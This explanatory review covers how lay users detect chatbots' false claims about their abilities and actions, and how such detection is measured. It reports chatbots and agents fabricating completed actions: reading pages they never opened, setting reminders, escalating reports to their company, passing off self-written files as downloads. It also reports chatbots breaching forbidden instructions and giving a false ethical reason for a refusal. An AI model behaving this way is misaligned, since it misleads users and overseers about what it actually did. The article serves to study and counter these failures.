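# How lay users detect chatbots' overstated abilities and inconsistent replies

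## What users have to detect, and how detection is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. Most people who talk to chatbots are lay users, who have no specialist knowledge of how language models work. A pharmacist who asks about drug interactions knows a great deal about drugs but may still be a lay user. Lay users must decide for themselves whether to believe a reply. This includes judging whether the chatbot did what it claims to have done and whether its replies are consistent with what it said earlier.

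Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a link to her city's page on rental deposits and asks for a summary. The chatbot cannot open web pages, but it replies that it has read the page and that landlords must return a deposit within 30 days. It adds that it cannot advise on individual cases, then tells her in the next sentence to withhold her last month's rent. Later in the same reply, it gives the deadline as 14 days.

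The chatbot's claim to have read the page is a capability overstatement, which means claiming an ability, access or authority it does not have, or an action it has not completed. The claim is false even if 30 days happens to be the correct period. The summary is also fabricated compliance, because it presents an impossible request as carried out. Fabricated compliance also appears in logs of real conversations. Anthropic's help page for Claude users, *Claude is producing links that don’t work*, warns that the chatbot may falsely claim to have sent emails or produced external documents.

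The advice about the rent crosses a stated limit, which is a restriction that the chatbot, its provider or the user has announced. Even if the advice is good, the chatbot's behavior does not match the announced limit, and the tenant cannot tell whether that limit was ever real. The two deadlines form a contradiction because they cannot both be true of the same deposit. The tenant can see that at least one is wrong without knowing housing law, but she cannot tell from the contradiction alone which one it is, or whether both are wrong.

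If the legal period is 21 days, each figure is also an ordinary factual error, like the wrong dates, wrong definitions and invented citations that OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives as examples. If the chatbot had given the same wrong figure throughout, the conversation might not have exposed the mistake. The same reply can therefore fail in several ways at once, and the tenant needs different knowledge to catch different failures. To catch the overstatement, she must know what the product can do today or check for evidence of the action outside the reply. To catch the crossed limit and the contradiction, she only needs to remember what came before and compare. To catch the factual error, she needs outside knowledge.

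### How a chatbot produces a reply

The way a model generates text explains why all of these failures can appear in fluent, orderly prose. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes what a model has learned from any particular reply. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A selection rule picks one, the system adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The selection is often partly random, so the same question can lead to different replies.

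Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "30", 0.3 to "14" and 0.2 to "21" at the point in its reply where the deadline belongs. Two fresh conversations will then produce the same figure 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) and different figures 62% of the time. The wording around the number may sound equally confident in both.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, measured how consistently chatbots answer the same question, using 270 questions about digital security and privacy that real users had asked chatbots. They put each question to each of five models ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if its answers supported one another more than they conflicted, and by this lenient threshold the models were consistent on 90% to 97% of the questions. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 answered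 in one run that HTTPS guarantees encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption, although both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. Llama 4 had the highest consistency of the five models but the lowest average quality, so getting the same answer twice is not enough to show that the answer is good.

Product settings may also affect consistency, in ways a user could hardly predict. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares repeated runs with web search on and off. In the chat interface, the share of inconsistent answers rose with search on from 14.7% to 21.2% on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, but fell from 12.3% to 8.4% on a test of safety knowledge. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons.

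A chatbot product combines a model with other components, which may include tools such as web search, a file reader or a connection to an email account. The chatbot can open a page or send a message only through such a tool. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview*, the available tools depend on "your subscription level and settings". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* includes web search in the free version but warns that the default model and the limits can change. Tools can also become unavailable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page still explains how to start agent mode, below a notice that agent mode is no longer available.

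Changes like these alter which claims are false. Anthropic told users in an older version of its help page that Claude had no access to the internet. The newer version rules out only tools that are "not explicitly integrated". A user who learned the old rule would now reject some true statements about web pages Claude has opened.

The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. As Lin explains, a chatbot can use earlier parts of a conversation only while they remain in the text the product feeds to the model, or if the product has stored them elsewhere and puts them back. A promise made early in a very long conversation may therefore no longer be in the input by the time the chatbot breaks it.

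An obvious remedy is to ask the chatbot what it can do, and people do ask. In a sample of 450 security and privacy prompts, Kim and colleagues found 46 that asked about the chatbot itself, including its training data and privacy practices. But the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text. Sometimes it has useful information to draw on. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps begin every conversation with instructions that include up-to-date information about the company's models and products. The model also receives descriptions of its tools as text. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and received a list of names, including tools for creating files and searching for images.

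When the input contains nothing relevant, the model can still produce a plausible description of its abilities based on what its training text suggests chatbots can do. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) argues that the same mechanism produces both accurate self-descriptions and confident inventions. Statements of doubt are produced the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that calls itself uncertain may be repeating how people express uncertainty in similar contexts, without having monitored anything.

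Experiments partly support this caution. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own answers. In one case GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both a generation old by the end of 2026, correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when a separate query showed them the insertion and asked whether it would change their answer, both models answered no. Across the benchmark, models predicted their answers somewhat better than a rule that ignores the individual example, so their self-reports carry some information. The tests concerned answers, not access to tools, so they bear only indirectly on a claim such as "I have read your link". Users do best to check that claim like any other.

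### Noticing, doubting, verifying and relying

Noticing, doubting, verifying (checking the reply against something other than itself) and changing one's reliance often follow one another, but any of them can occur without the next. The tenant may notice that her chatbot has given two deadlines but doubt neither, because she assumes that they cover different situations. She may doubt the reply and do nothing. She may look for the rule, land on another city's page and be reassured. Or she may find the right rule and withhold the rent anyway because she needs the money.

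Studies measure whether people end up relying on an AI's answer more often than whether they doubted or checked it first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people pursued a goal with an AI's help. It separates scepticism, verification and reliance, and divides verification into attempted and successful, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning makes participants follow fewer wrong answers, researchers usually infer that doubt rose. That inference can be wrong, because general doubt and reliance don't always change together. In one experiment the review describes, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence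 of particular false statements.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as the observable behaviour of acting on its output or adopting it. People may use an answer from a chatbot they distrust because a deadline is close, or sometimes prefer their own answer even though they trust the chatbot. Trust questionnaires are therefore poor evidence of what people do with a faulty reply, and neither trust nor reliance measures show what people noticed.

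### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A researcher can measure detection itself by showing people a mix of faulty and sound replies and asking them to flag the faulty ones. For example, a user might see 100 replies, 20 of them faulty.

| | Flagged | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound replies | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct passes) | 80 |

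The hit rate H is the share of faulty replies that the user flags, here 12/20, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound replies that she flags, here 8/80, or 0.10. Of her 20 flags, 12 are right. This share is also 0.60, but it matches the hit rate only by coincidence, because it depends on how common faults are. If only 5 replies in 100 were faulty, a user with the same H and F would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 sound replies, so only about a quarter of her flags would be right.

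Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. It assumes that every reply gives the user some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty replies give more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The user flags a reply when the evidence passes her threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the method to language models' own decisions to act, sets out the usual formulas for two bell curves of equal width:

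d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves' averages, measured in units of spread. For this user it is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. A person who flagged replies by tossing a coin would have a d' of zero. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. Hers is about 0.51, and the positive sign means she is reluctant to flag.

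If someone then tells her to be more suspicious of chatbots in general, her threshold moves but her d' stays at 1.53, because she has learned nothing about what faulty replies look like.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty replies flagged, of 20 | Sound replies flagged, of 80 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 16 | 18 | 47% |
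| −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 18 | 32 | 36% |

A lower threshold takes in more of both curves, so hits and false alarms rise together. A study that counted only hits would report a large improvement. Because scoring hits alone rewards suspicion, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that tests of checking skill include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and score those as well. They also address a problem with short tests, where a person who catches three errors out of three has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.875. The same correction applies to false alarms.

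How suspicious a user should be depends on the stakes. Under Peh and colleagues' rule, she should flag a reply when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty reply as from a sound one. β is the ratio of sound to faulty replies, multiplied by the stakes of judging a sound reply correctly and divided by the stakes of judging a faulty one correctly. In the example, sound replies outnumber faulty ones by four to one. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, β is 4, which corresponds to a criterion of about 0.90 for someone with her sensitivity. Her actual criterion is 0.51, so she flags slightly too much. If a missed fault does four times the harm of a false alarm, β falls to 1 and the best criterion is 0, so her criterion of 0.51 makes her too trusting.

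Readers have to check which event a study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. With these labels, the user in the example has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Her d' does not change, but c becomes −0.51. The paper's analysis also includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so its rates would not match those of a flagging test even after relabelling.

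*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of testing users on genuine answers as well as fabricated ones. In this experiment, 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine answers: three genuine, three with minor fabrications and three with major ones. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw ready-made search results, and some had to run a search themselves. Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of fabricated answers, with no detectable difference between them. Only the participants who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher than the group without search did, a difference that a study without genuine answers could not have found. The difference was statistically modest (p = .036), and participants rated answers on a five-point scale instead of flagging them.

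### Confidence and calibration

Flags are all-or-nothing, so they don't show how confident a user is in each reply. User calibration is how closely a user's confidence in replies matches how often those replies are right. To measure it, a researcher asks the user how confident they are, as a percentage, that each reply is right, groups replies with similar confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The next example is another invented user, again with 100 replies, 80 of them right.

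| Confidence band | Replies | Average confidence | Replies that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 42 (84%) | +11 points |
| Middle | 30 | 75% | 24 (80%) | −5 points |
| Low | 20 | 55% | 14 (70%) | −15 points |

She trusts the replies too much when she feels sure and too little when she feels unsure. The gap between her confidence and the replies' accuracy averages 10 points across the bands, ignoring its sign and weighting each band by its number of replies. The overall averages hide these errors because they nearly cancel out, so her confidence over all 100 replies is 81% and their accuracy is 80%.

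A user can be well calibrated and still be poor at detecting faulty replies. If 80% of replies were correct, someone who answered "80%" to every one would have no calibration gap but would be unable to tell faulty replies from sound ones. Nahar and colleagues asked about users' confidence in their own verdicts, which differs from confidence in the reply because a user may be very sure that an answer is wrong.

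### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many experiments record whether the participant's final answer agrees with the AI's, instead of asking for flags or percentages. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people adopt, and under-reliance is the share of right ones they reject. In everyday life, over-reliance can also mean handing so much work to the AI that it harms one's own goals, which agreement scores do not measure.

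The overall rate at which users agree with a chatbot shows little about whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Imagine a chatbot that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One user accepts all 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones. Another accepts all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Both agree with the chatbot 80% of the time, but the first has no over-reliance or under-reliance, while the second has 100% over-reliance (accepting every wrong answer) and 25% under-reliance (rejecting 20 of the 80 right ones). Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, and classify them as a measure of reliance that doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

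Even agreement with a wrong answer does not prove that the user missed an error the AI introduced. She may have reached the same answer before seeing the reply, or she may have doubted the reply but accepted it because checking would have taken too long or the experiment gave her no other way to continue. To address the first possibility, 20 of the 22 studies had participants answer before they saw the AI's advice and then let them revise. Researchers can then count how many participants who started out right kept their answer after receiving wrong advice, and how many who started out wrong switched after receiving right advice.

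This design separates persuasion from coincidence, but it does not show why a person kept a correct first answer after seeing a wrong reply. The person may have spotted the flaw in the reply, or may be someone who never changes their mind. To find out which, a researcher has to ask what people noticed or watch what they check.

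## False claims about abilities and completed actions

### From request to reply

A false claim about an action usually follows a request that assumes the chatbot has a certain ability. The tenant assumed the chatbot could open links when she pasted one to her city's page. It could not, but the link and the topic gave it enough material to write something plausible about rental deposits.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) found five kinds of reply to such requests in logs of real conversations.

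| Kind of reply | Example | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot states that it cannot browse the internet | The limit itself |
| Qualified answer | It writes a program to collect data from a page it has not opened, and adds that the program may need adjusting to the site | A hint that something is missing |
| Substitute task | Instead of a picture, it supplies a program that would draw one | That there is no picture |
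| Fabricated compliance | It lists the "key points" of a page it has not opened | Nothing amiss, unless she knows the page |
| Silent attempt | It gives the answer to a long calculation without explaining how it got there | An answer that may be right or wrong |

One conversation can contain several false claims of this kind. A user kept asking a chatbot to show the contents of a log file, although the file's location was only a placeholder from the chatbot's own earlier example. The chatbot explained this at first, but after repeated requests it invented a log file and the output of a program that had supposedly read it. A user who sees this could easily conclude that the chatbot can read files if asked persistently. Refusals can also mislead by giving the wrong reason. When another user wanted data from a website, the chatbot said that collecting it would be unethical, when in fact it had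 no internet access.

Whether a user can tell that a chatbot didn't do what it claimed depends on what she asked for. She can see that a picture is missing, but if she asked for a summary of a web page, she gets one whether or not the chatbot opened the page. She will learn that it didn't only if she already knows the page, opens it herself, or acts on the summary and runs into trouble.

### Impossible requests in logs from 2023–24

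Researchers reading a conversation log often can't tell whether a chatbot did what it claimed, because they don't know which tools it had. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A website had given people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for sharing their transcripts. The site's source code shows that it gave the models no tools, so any claim to have opened a page, run a program or set a reminder was false.

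The team used language models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code for eight kinds of request that assume the chatbot has an ability it lacks. People then read every flagged conversation. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in languages other than English, the team had 754 hand-annotated conversations, 450 of which contained at least one such request. Nobody read the unflagged conversations, so the true number is probably higher. An impossible request also doesn't prove that the user held a mistaken belief, since some people type such things to see what will happen.

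Explicit refusals appeared in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate varied widely with the ability the user assumed the chatbot had, as the figures for the four most common abilities show.

| Presupposed ability | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | IP addresses with the same kind of request in two or more conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
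| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Making images and other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" anywhere in the conversation, which misses softer admissions. Their labelling rules explain some of the gap between images and web pages. If a user asked for a plot and seemed content with a program that would draw it, the team did not count the request as a misconception, so the remaining image conversations were more likely to contain a refusal. The pattern still makes sense, because a chatbot that can only write text cannot easily fake a drawing but can write a fake page summary that looks just like a real one.

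The last column uses IP addresses, which identify internet connections, as a rough stand-in for individual people. People who asked the chatbot to read web pages often tried again in later conversations, and nobody who asked for an image did. Users may learn from failures they can see. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead that a user whose request visibly fails may give up on the chatbot and disappear from the logs, while a user who receives a convincing fake has a reason to come back. The logs don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right. Programmers may also need web pages more often than pictures. The researchers adjusted for how many conversations each address contributed, but that does not remove differences in what people needed.

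Individual conversations show more directly how users catch a fabrication. One user asked the chatbot to look at a page of software documentation, and it replied with "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. In a similar case, the user knew the article and objected at once that the summary was about the wrong topic. The error was obvious to someone who knew the source, but people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the source.

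Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The chatbot said it had set the reminder for 2 p.m., a time the user had never mentioned, and promised to deliver it. Nothing in the conversation would have shown that this was false, so the user would have found out only when no reminder came two days later.

A third user, playing a chess-like game, told the chatbot to call a random function that would return a number from 1 to 8. The chatbot reported that the function had returned 3. Several turns later the user asked how the call worked, reasoned that a random function must run somewhere, and suggested that the chatbot had made the numbers up. The chatbot then described them as "purely hypothetical examples". The user could not have detected the fabrication from the result alone, because a real random function was as likely to return 3 as any other number. Detecting it required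 some idea of how computers work, which many lay users don't have.

Other fabrications were easier to catch. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot displayed the "output" of a program it had not run. This output listed two combinations that added up to 389 but contained 6 and 14, which were not on the user's list. Anyone could have spotted the extra numbers by comparing the reply with the question.

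Users don't always make such comparisons, or at least don't mention them. In what looked like a homework problem, the chatbot calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, less than one degree above absolute zero, and the user went on to the next question. The user may have missed the error, or noticed it and looked up the answer elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals but not fabrications or users' challenges to them, so their study doesn't show how often users detected fabrications.

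### Promises of help in an emergency

The chatbots in WildChat mostly claimed abilities that users had asked for, but a chatbot can also claim abilities without being asked. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models the role of an assistant at a place such as a water park or a bar, but gave them no tools and did not tell them what the assistant could do. The models then received a description of an injury or a dispute. Lee ran 17 scenarios 100 times on each model, for a total of 13,600 sessions, and recorded how often a model claimed a real-world action it could not perform.

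The coding rule depends on who is supposed to act. "Tell a staff member, and they will contact the police" does not count, because it sends the user to real people. "I'll call the police" counts, and so does an offer such as "Do you want me to call the staff?", because the model cannot call anyone even if the user agrees. The rates therefore combine claims that help is already on its way with offers that have not yet misled anyone about a completed action.

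Most scenarios came in two versions. In one, a single person described what had happened and asked for help. In the other, the people involved argued with each other in front of the assistant. The averages below come from Lee's rates for six scenarios set at a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library, and two about conflict between partners.

| Model | One person's account | Multi-party exchange | Partner conflict, multi-party |
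|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

All eight models made more false claims when several people were talking. Few people use chatbots this way today, so the first column better reflects ordinary use, though its averages hide large differences between scenarios. When one person described a fight over a poolside spot, Claude made a false claim in 57% of sessions, GPT-5.6 in 95%, and Gemini and Grok in all of them. None of the four made one in any session when one person described unwanted sexual contact at the same pool.

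The low rates for partner conflict are surprising at first, because one scenario involved a bladed weapon and a head injury. When one person gave the account, no model made a false claim in any session, and even in the multi-party versions the highest rate for any model was 40%. Lee suggests that developers have trained models to respond to domestic violence in specific ways, such as by giving the number of a crisis line. In Lee's view, models have no such trained response to a fight over a poolside spot, so they infer from their role what a real assistant could do and claim to do it. The models mentioned a crisis line in 76% to 100% of sessions when one person described partner violence, which fits this explanation. But Lee had no access to the training data and could not test it directly.

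Each scenario had only one wording, so a rephrased version might produce quite different rates. The multi-party versions also included extra instructions about the reply's format. The study shows what users might face, but because it had no human participants, it cannot show whether a person with a bleeding forehead would believe that the bar's assistant had called an ambulance.

### Tools that exist but did not run

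A system with tools can search the web or send an email, but it can also claim to have done so when the tool failed or never ran. Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, they reported that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and justifies the fabrications at length when users confront it.

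*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a series of steps with tools. The researchers deliberately removed tools or asked for files that could not be downloaded. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source of information without telling the user. Several models created a file themselves and passed it off as the download.

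Developers now test for this behavior before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes two relevant comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks, Sol made misleading statements in its final replies at about four times Astra's rate. These included false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks, and work still running in the background. In the second comparison, the models received a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as Astra.

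These ratios suggest a large improvement, but a user can't tell from them how often to expect a false claim. A fourfold difference could mean a drop from 40% to 10%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the programming tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonest replies, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such replies. The company warns that the rates from the programming tasks do not match those in real use.

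False claims of this kind can also end up in documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly stated in an internal research draft that an equation had been computed and verified. A colleague who read the draft later would see an ordinary statement of fact, with no sign that a chatbot wrote it to make them suspicious. Anthropic also reports this kind of problem in a system card case study called "Misrepresenting tool results".

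### A report that nobody received

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours in 2025 in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world was in danger. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then wanted OpenAI to know what had happened.

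ChatGPT told Brooks that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It added that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. These claims were false. According to the news site Futurism, Brooks wrote, "Prove to me you're self reporting." ChatGPT responded with more text, this time about an automatic alert inside OpenAI's systems.

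Brooks had already noticed that the chatbot had misled him, and he doubted its new claim and asked for evidence. But he could not check whether OpenAI had received the supposed report, and the only evidence the chatbot offered was another claim of the same kind. He also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff. Their replies were mostly generic, included advice about personalisation settings, and did not clarify whether anyone had seen the chatbot's report.

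Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, later read the whole conversation. He knew how the company's systems worked and believed that ChatGPT had no way to report a conversation. Yet he found its claims to the contrary so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Adler's technical knowledge gave him good reason to doubt the claims, but he still had to ask the company whether the product had changed. As a former employee, he had a better chance than most users of getting a clear answer.

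Brooks's case is extreme, and similar cases come from people who have already suffered harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. One category covered messages in which the chatbot implied access, actions or commitments that were implausible for it. Every participant received messages that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities or its sentience (its capacity to feel).

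Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities or sentience. Such claims may keep people talking, or they may be more common in conversations that already absorb the user. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample, so the exact frequencies are uncertain. Because the researchers selected people who reported harm, their results cannot show how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

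### Looking for a trace outside the conversation

Users need to know whether a chatbot took the particular action it claims, which they can't reliably infer from general rules about its abilities. The rule "chatbots cannot browse" would have been right every time in WildChat, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it is wrong about products with browsing. It is also wrong to assume that a chatbot with a search tool must have searched, because the tool may be broken.

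The cases above suggest that a better cue is whether success would leave something users can easily check outside the conversation, such as a sent message, a calendar entry or a working link. A claim is hard to test when plausible text can be mistaken for success.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's claims to have sent an email are true. The user asks whether it really sent the message. The chatbot answers yes 99% of the time if it did and 90% of the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier probability with the new evidence, a yes makes the probability that the email went out

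(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

so she has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that she looks in her folder of sent mail instead. A message that went out appears there 98% of the time, and she mistakenly thinks she sees one that did not go out 1% of the time. If she finds it, the probability rises to 99.7%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 7%. The folder is informative because its contents depend on whether the email was sent, whereas the chatbot's answer is nearly the same either way.

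| Claim | Where to look | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I sent the email" | The sent-mail folder | The message went to the wrong person or lacks the attachment |
| "I set a reminder" | The calendar or reminder list | The entry has the wrong date |
| "I downloaded the file" | The file and the original source | The chatbot wrote the file itself |
| "I read the page" | The page | The summary is right only because the facts were easy to guess |
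| "I ran the calculation" | A calculator, or the program run separately | The calculation answers the wrong question |
| "I reported this to the company" | A message from the company | The company replies without having seen any report |

A trace is good evidence only if the chatbot could not easily have produced it without doing the work. The agents that invented downloads left real files behind, so checking that a file existed would not have exposed them. A user would have had to open the file and compare it with the source. A link in a reply is even weaker evidence, because a model can write a web address as easily as any other text. When a user in WildChat asked for a picture of a pendulum, the chatbot supplied one image link after another, and the user looked at the result and saw that they didn't work.

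Reading is the hardest of these actions to test, because opening a page normally changes nothing that the user can see. The user can ask for a detail that is hard to guess and that only the page contains, such as the name of the office that handles complaints, and then check it there. In WildChat, a user asked for a program to analyse the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, and the chatbot used the correct column names without having opened the file, presumably because they were common in its training text. With a more obscure weather dataset, it made up column names and the program failed. The error message was an external trace, but the chatbot misdirected the user by telling them to check the data.

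Checking one or two details of a summary against a long document takes much less time than reading the whole document, so the summary can save the user time even if she has to open the source. The check can expose a summary that has nothing to do with the document, but it will miss errors in the parts she didn't check.

Some actions leave traces that appear too late to help the user. The user who asked for a reminder could have looked for a calendar entry right away instead of waiting two days. But a person who is told that paramedics are coming can only check by waiting for them, which delays a real call. In Lee's scenarios, the replies that made no false claim usually told users to call the emergency services or alert the staff themselves. A user who makes the call hears someone answer, so she doesn't have to judge whether a chatbot's promise is true.

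## Replies that cross limits the chatbot has stated

The tenant could compare two adjacent sentences and see that her chatbot had crossed a limit it had stated. Other limits are harder to check because users may have to remember them from long ago or may never have seen them.

| Who sets the limit | Example | What the user needs in order to notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | "I can't diagnose you" | Memory of the sentence and of what exactly it ruled out |
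| The provider, in public | A help page, or a "friend" setting in an app | To have read the page or chosen the setting |
| The provider or deploying organisation, in hidden instructions | "Never write the essay for the student" | Someone to tell them the rule |
| The user | "Don't bring this up again" | Memory of their own request |

Hidden instructions like these are usually called a system prompt. If a chatbot with the rule above gives a student a finished essay, the student sees only a helpful chatbot.

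Public promises can be almost as hard to check. Google says that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, "inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports on a Guardian investigation that accuses the company of downplaying these warnings. Someone looking up a symptom would have to know about the promise to notice a missing warning.

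### Rules that teachers set and students cannot see

For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that educators set up by writing instructions in ordinary language. They had each chatbot's instructions, so they could compare its replies with what the educator wanted. Nearly half the conversations came from educators trying out their own or a colleague's chatbot, so the failure rates cover only the other 900. Those were between 35 published chatbots and their intended users, mostly students.

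Two of the researchers independently labelled 45 conversations for 29 kinds of failure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.71. After they resolved their disagreements, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.85 against the agreed labels, so the team used it to label the remaining conversations. Both figures pool all 29 kinds of failure. If breaches of an explicit prohibition were as common in the 45 conversations as they were overall, there would be only seven or eight of them, too few to show how well the model detects that failure.

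| Failure | Share of the 900 conversations | Share in a trial with ten of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a step that the teacher's instructions require | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Does not explain at the start what it can do | 33.4% | 6.9% |
| Does something the instructions forbid | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Gives incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% |

Five chatbots accounted for more than half of the 900 conversations, so a few especially faulty ones could have raised the rates a lot. The trial is a useful comparison because it weighted ten chatbots equally. In the trial, 100 college students played the intended user with the original chatbots. Compared with incorrect content, skipped steps were still about four times as common, but forbidden actions were only slightly more common. Another 100 students used versions with extra instructions, including one to respect the teacher's boundaries, and the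 rate of forbidden actions fell to 5.0%. Whoever configures a chatbot can therefore reduce breaches that its users cannot detect.

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether students noticed the breaches. Three of their labels concern students' reactions: the student leaves before reaching the goal, the chatbot ignores a sign of confusion or frustration, or the chatbot fails to adjust after a correction. Each applied to at most 10% of conversations, but none measures noticing, because students leave for many reasons and the third label excludes corrections that the chatbot accepts. Some students may also welcome a breach. In the researchers' example of a forbidden action, the chatbot writes a full essay after the student rephrases the request twice.

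### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Medical disclaimers are the best-studied statements chatbots make about their own limits. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

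Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer in that study, and it remains common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) collected 908 replies that four models available in mid-2025 gave to real patients' questions. Of these replies, 97% pointed the patient to a medical professional, with stronger wording in more urgent cases.

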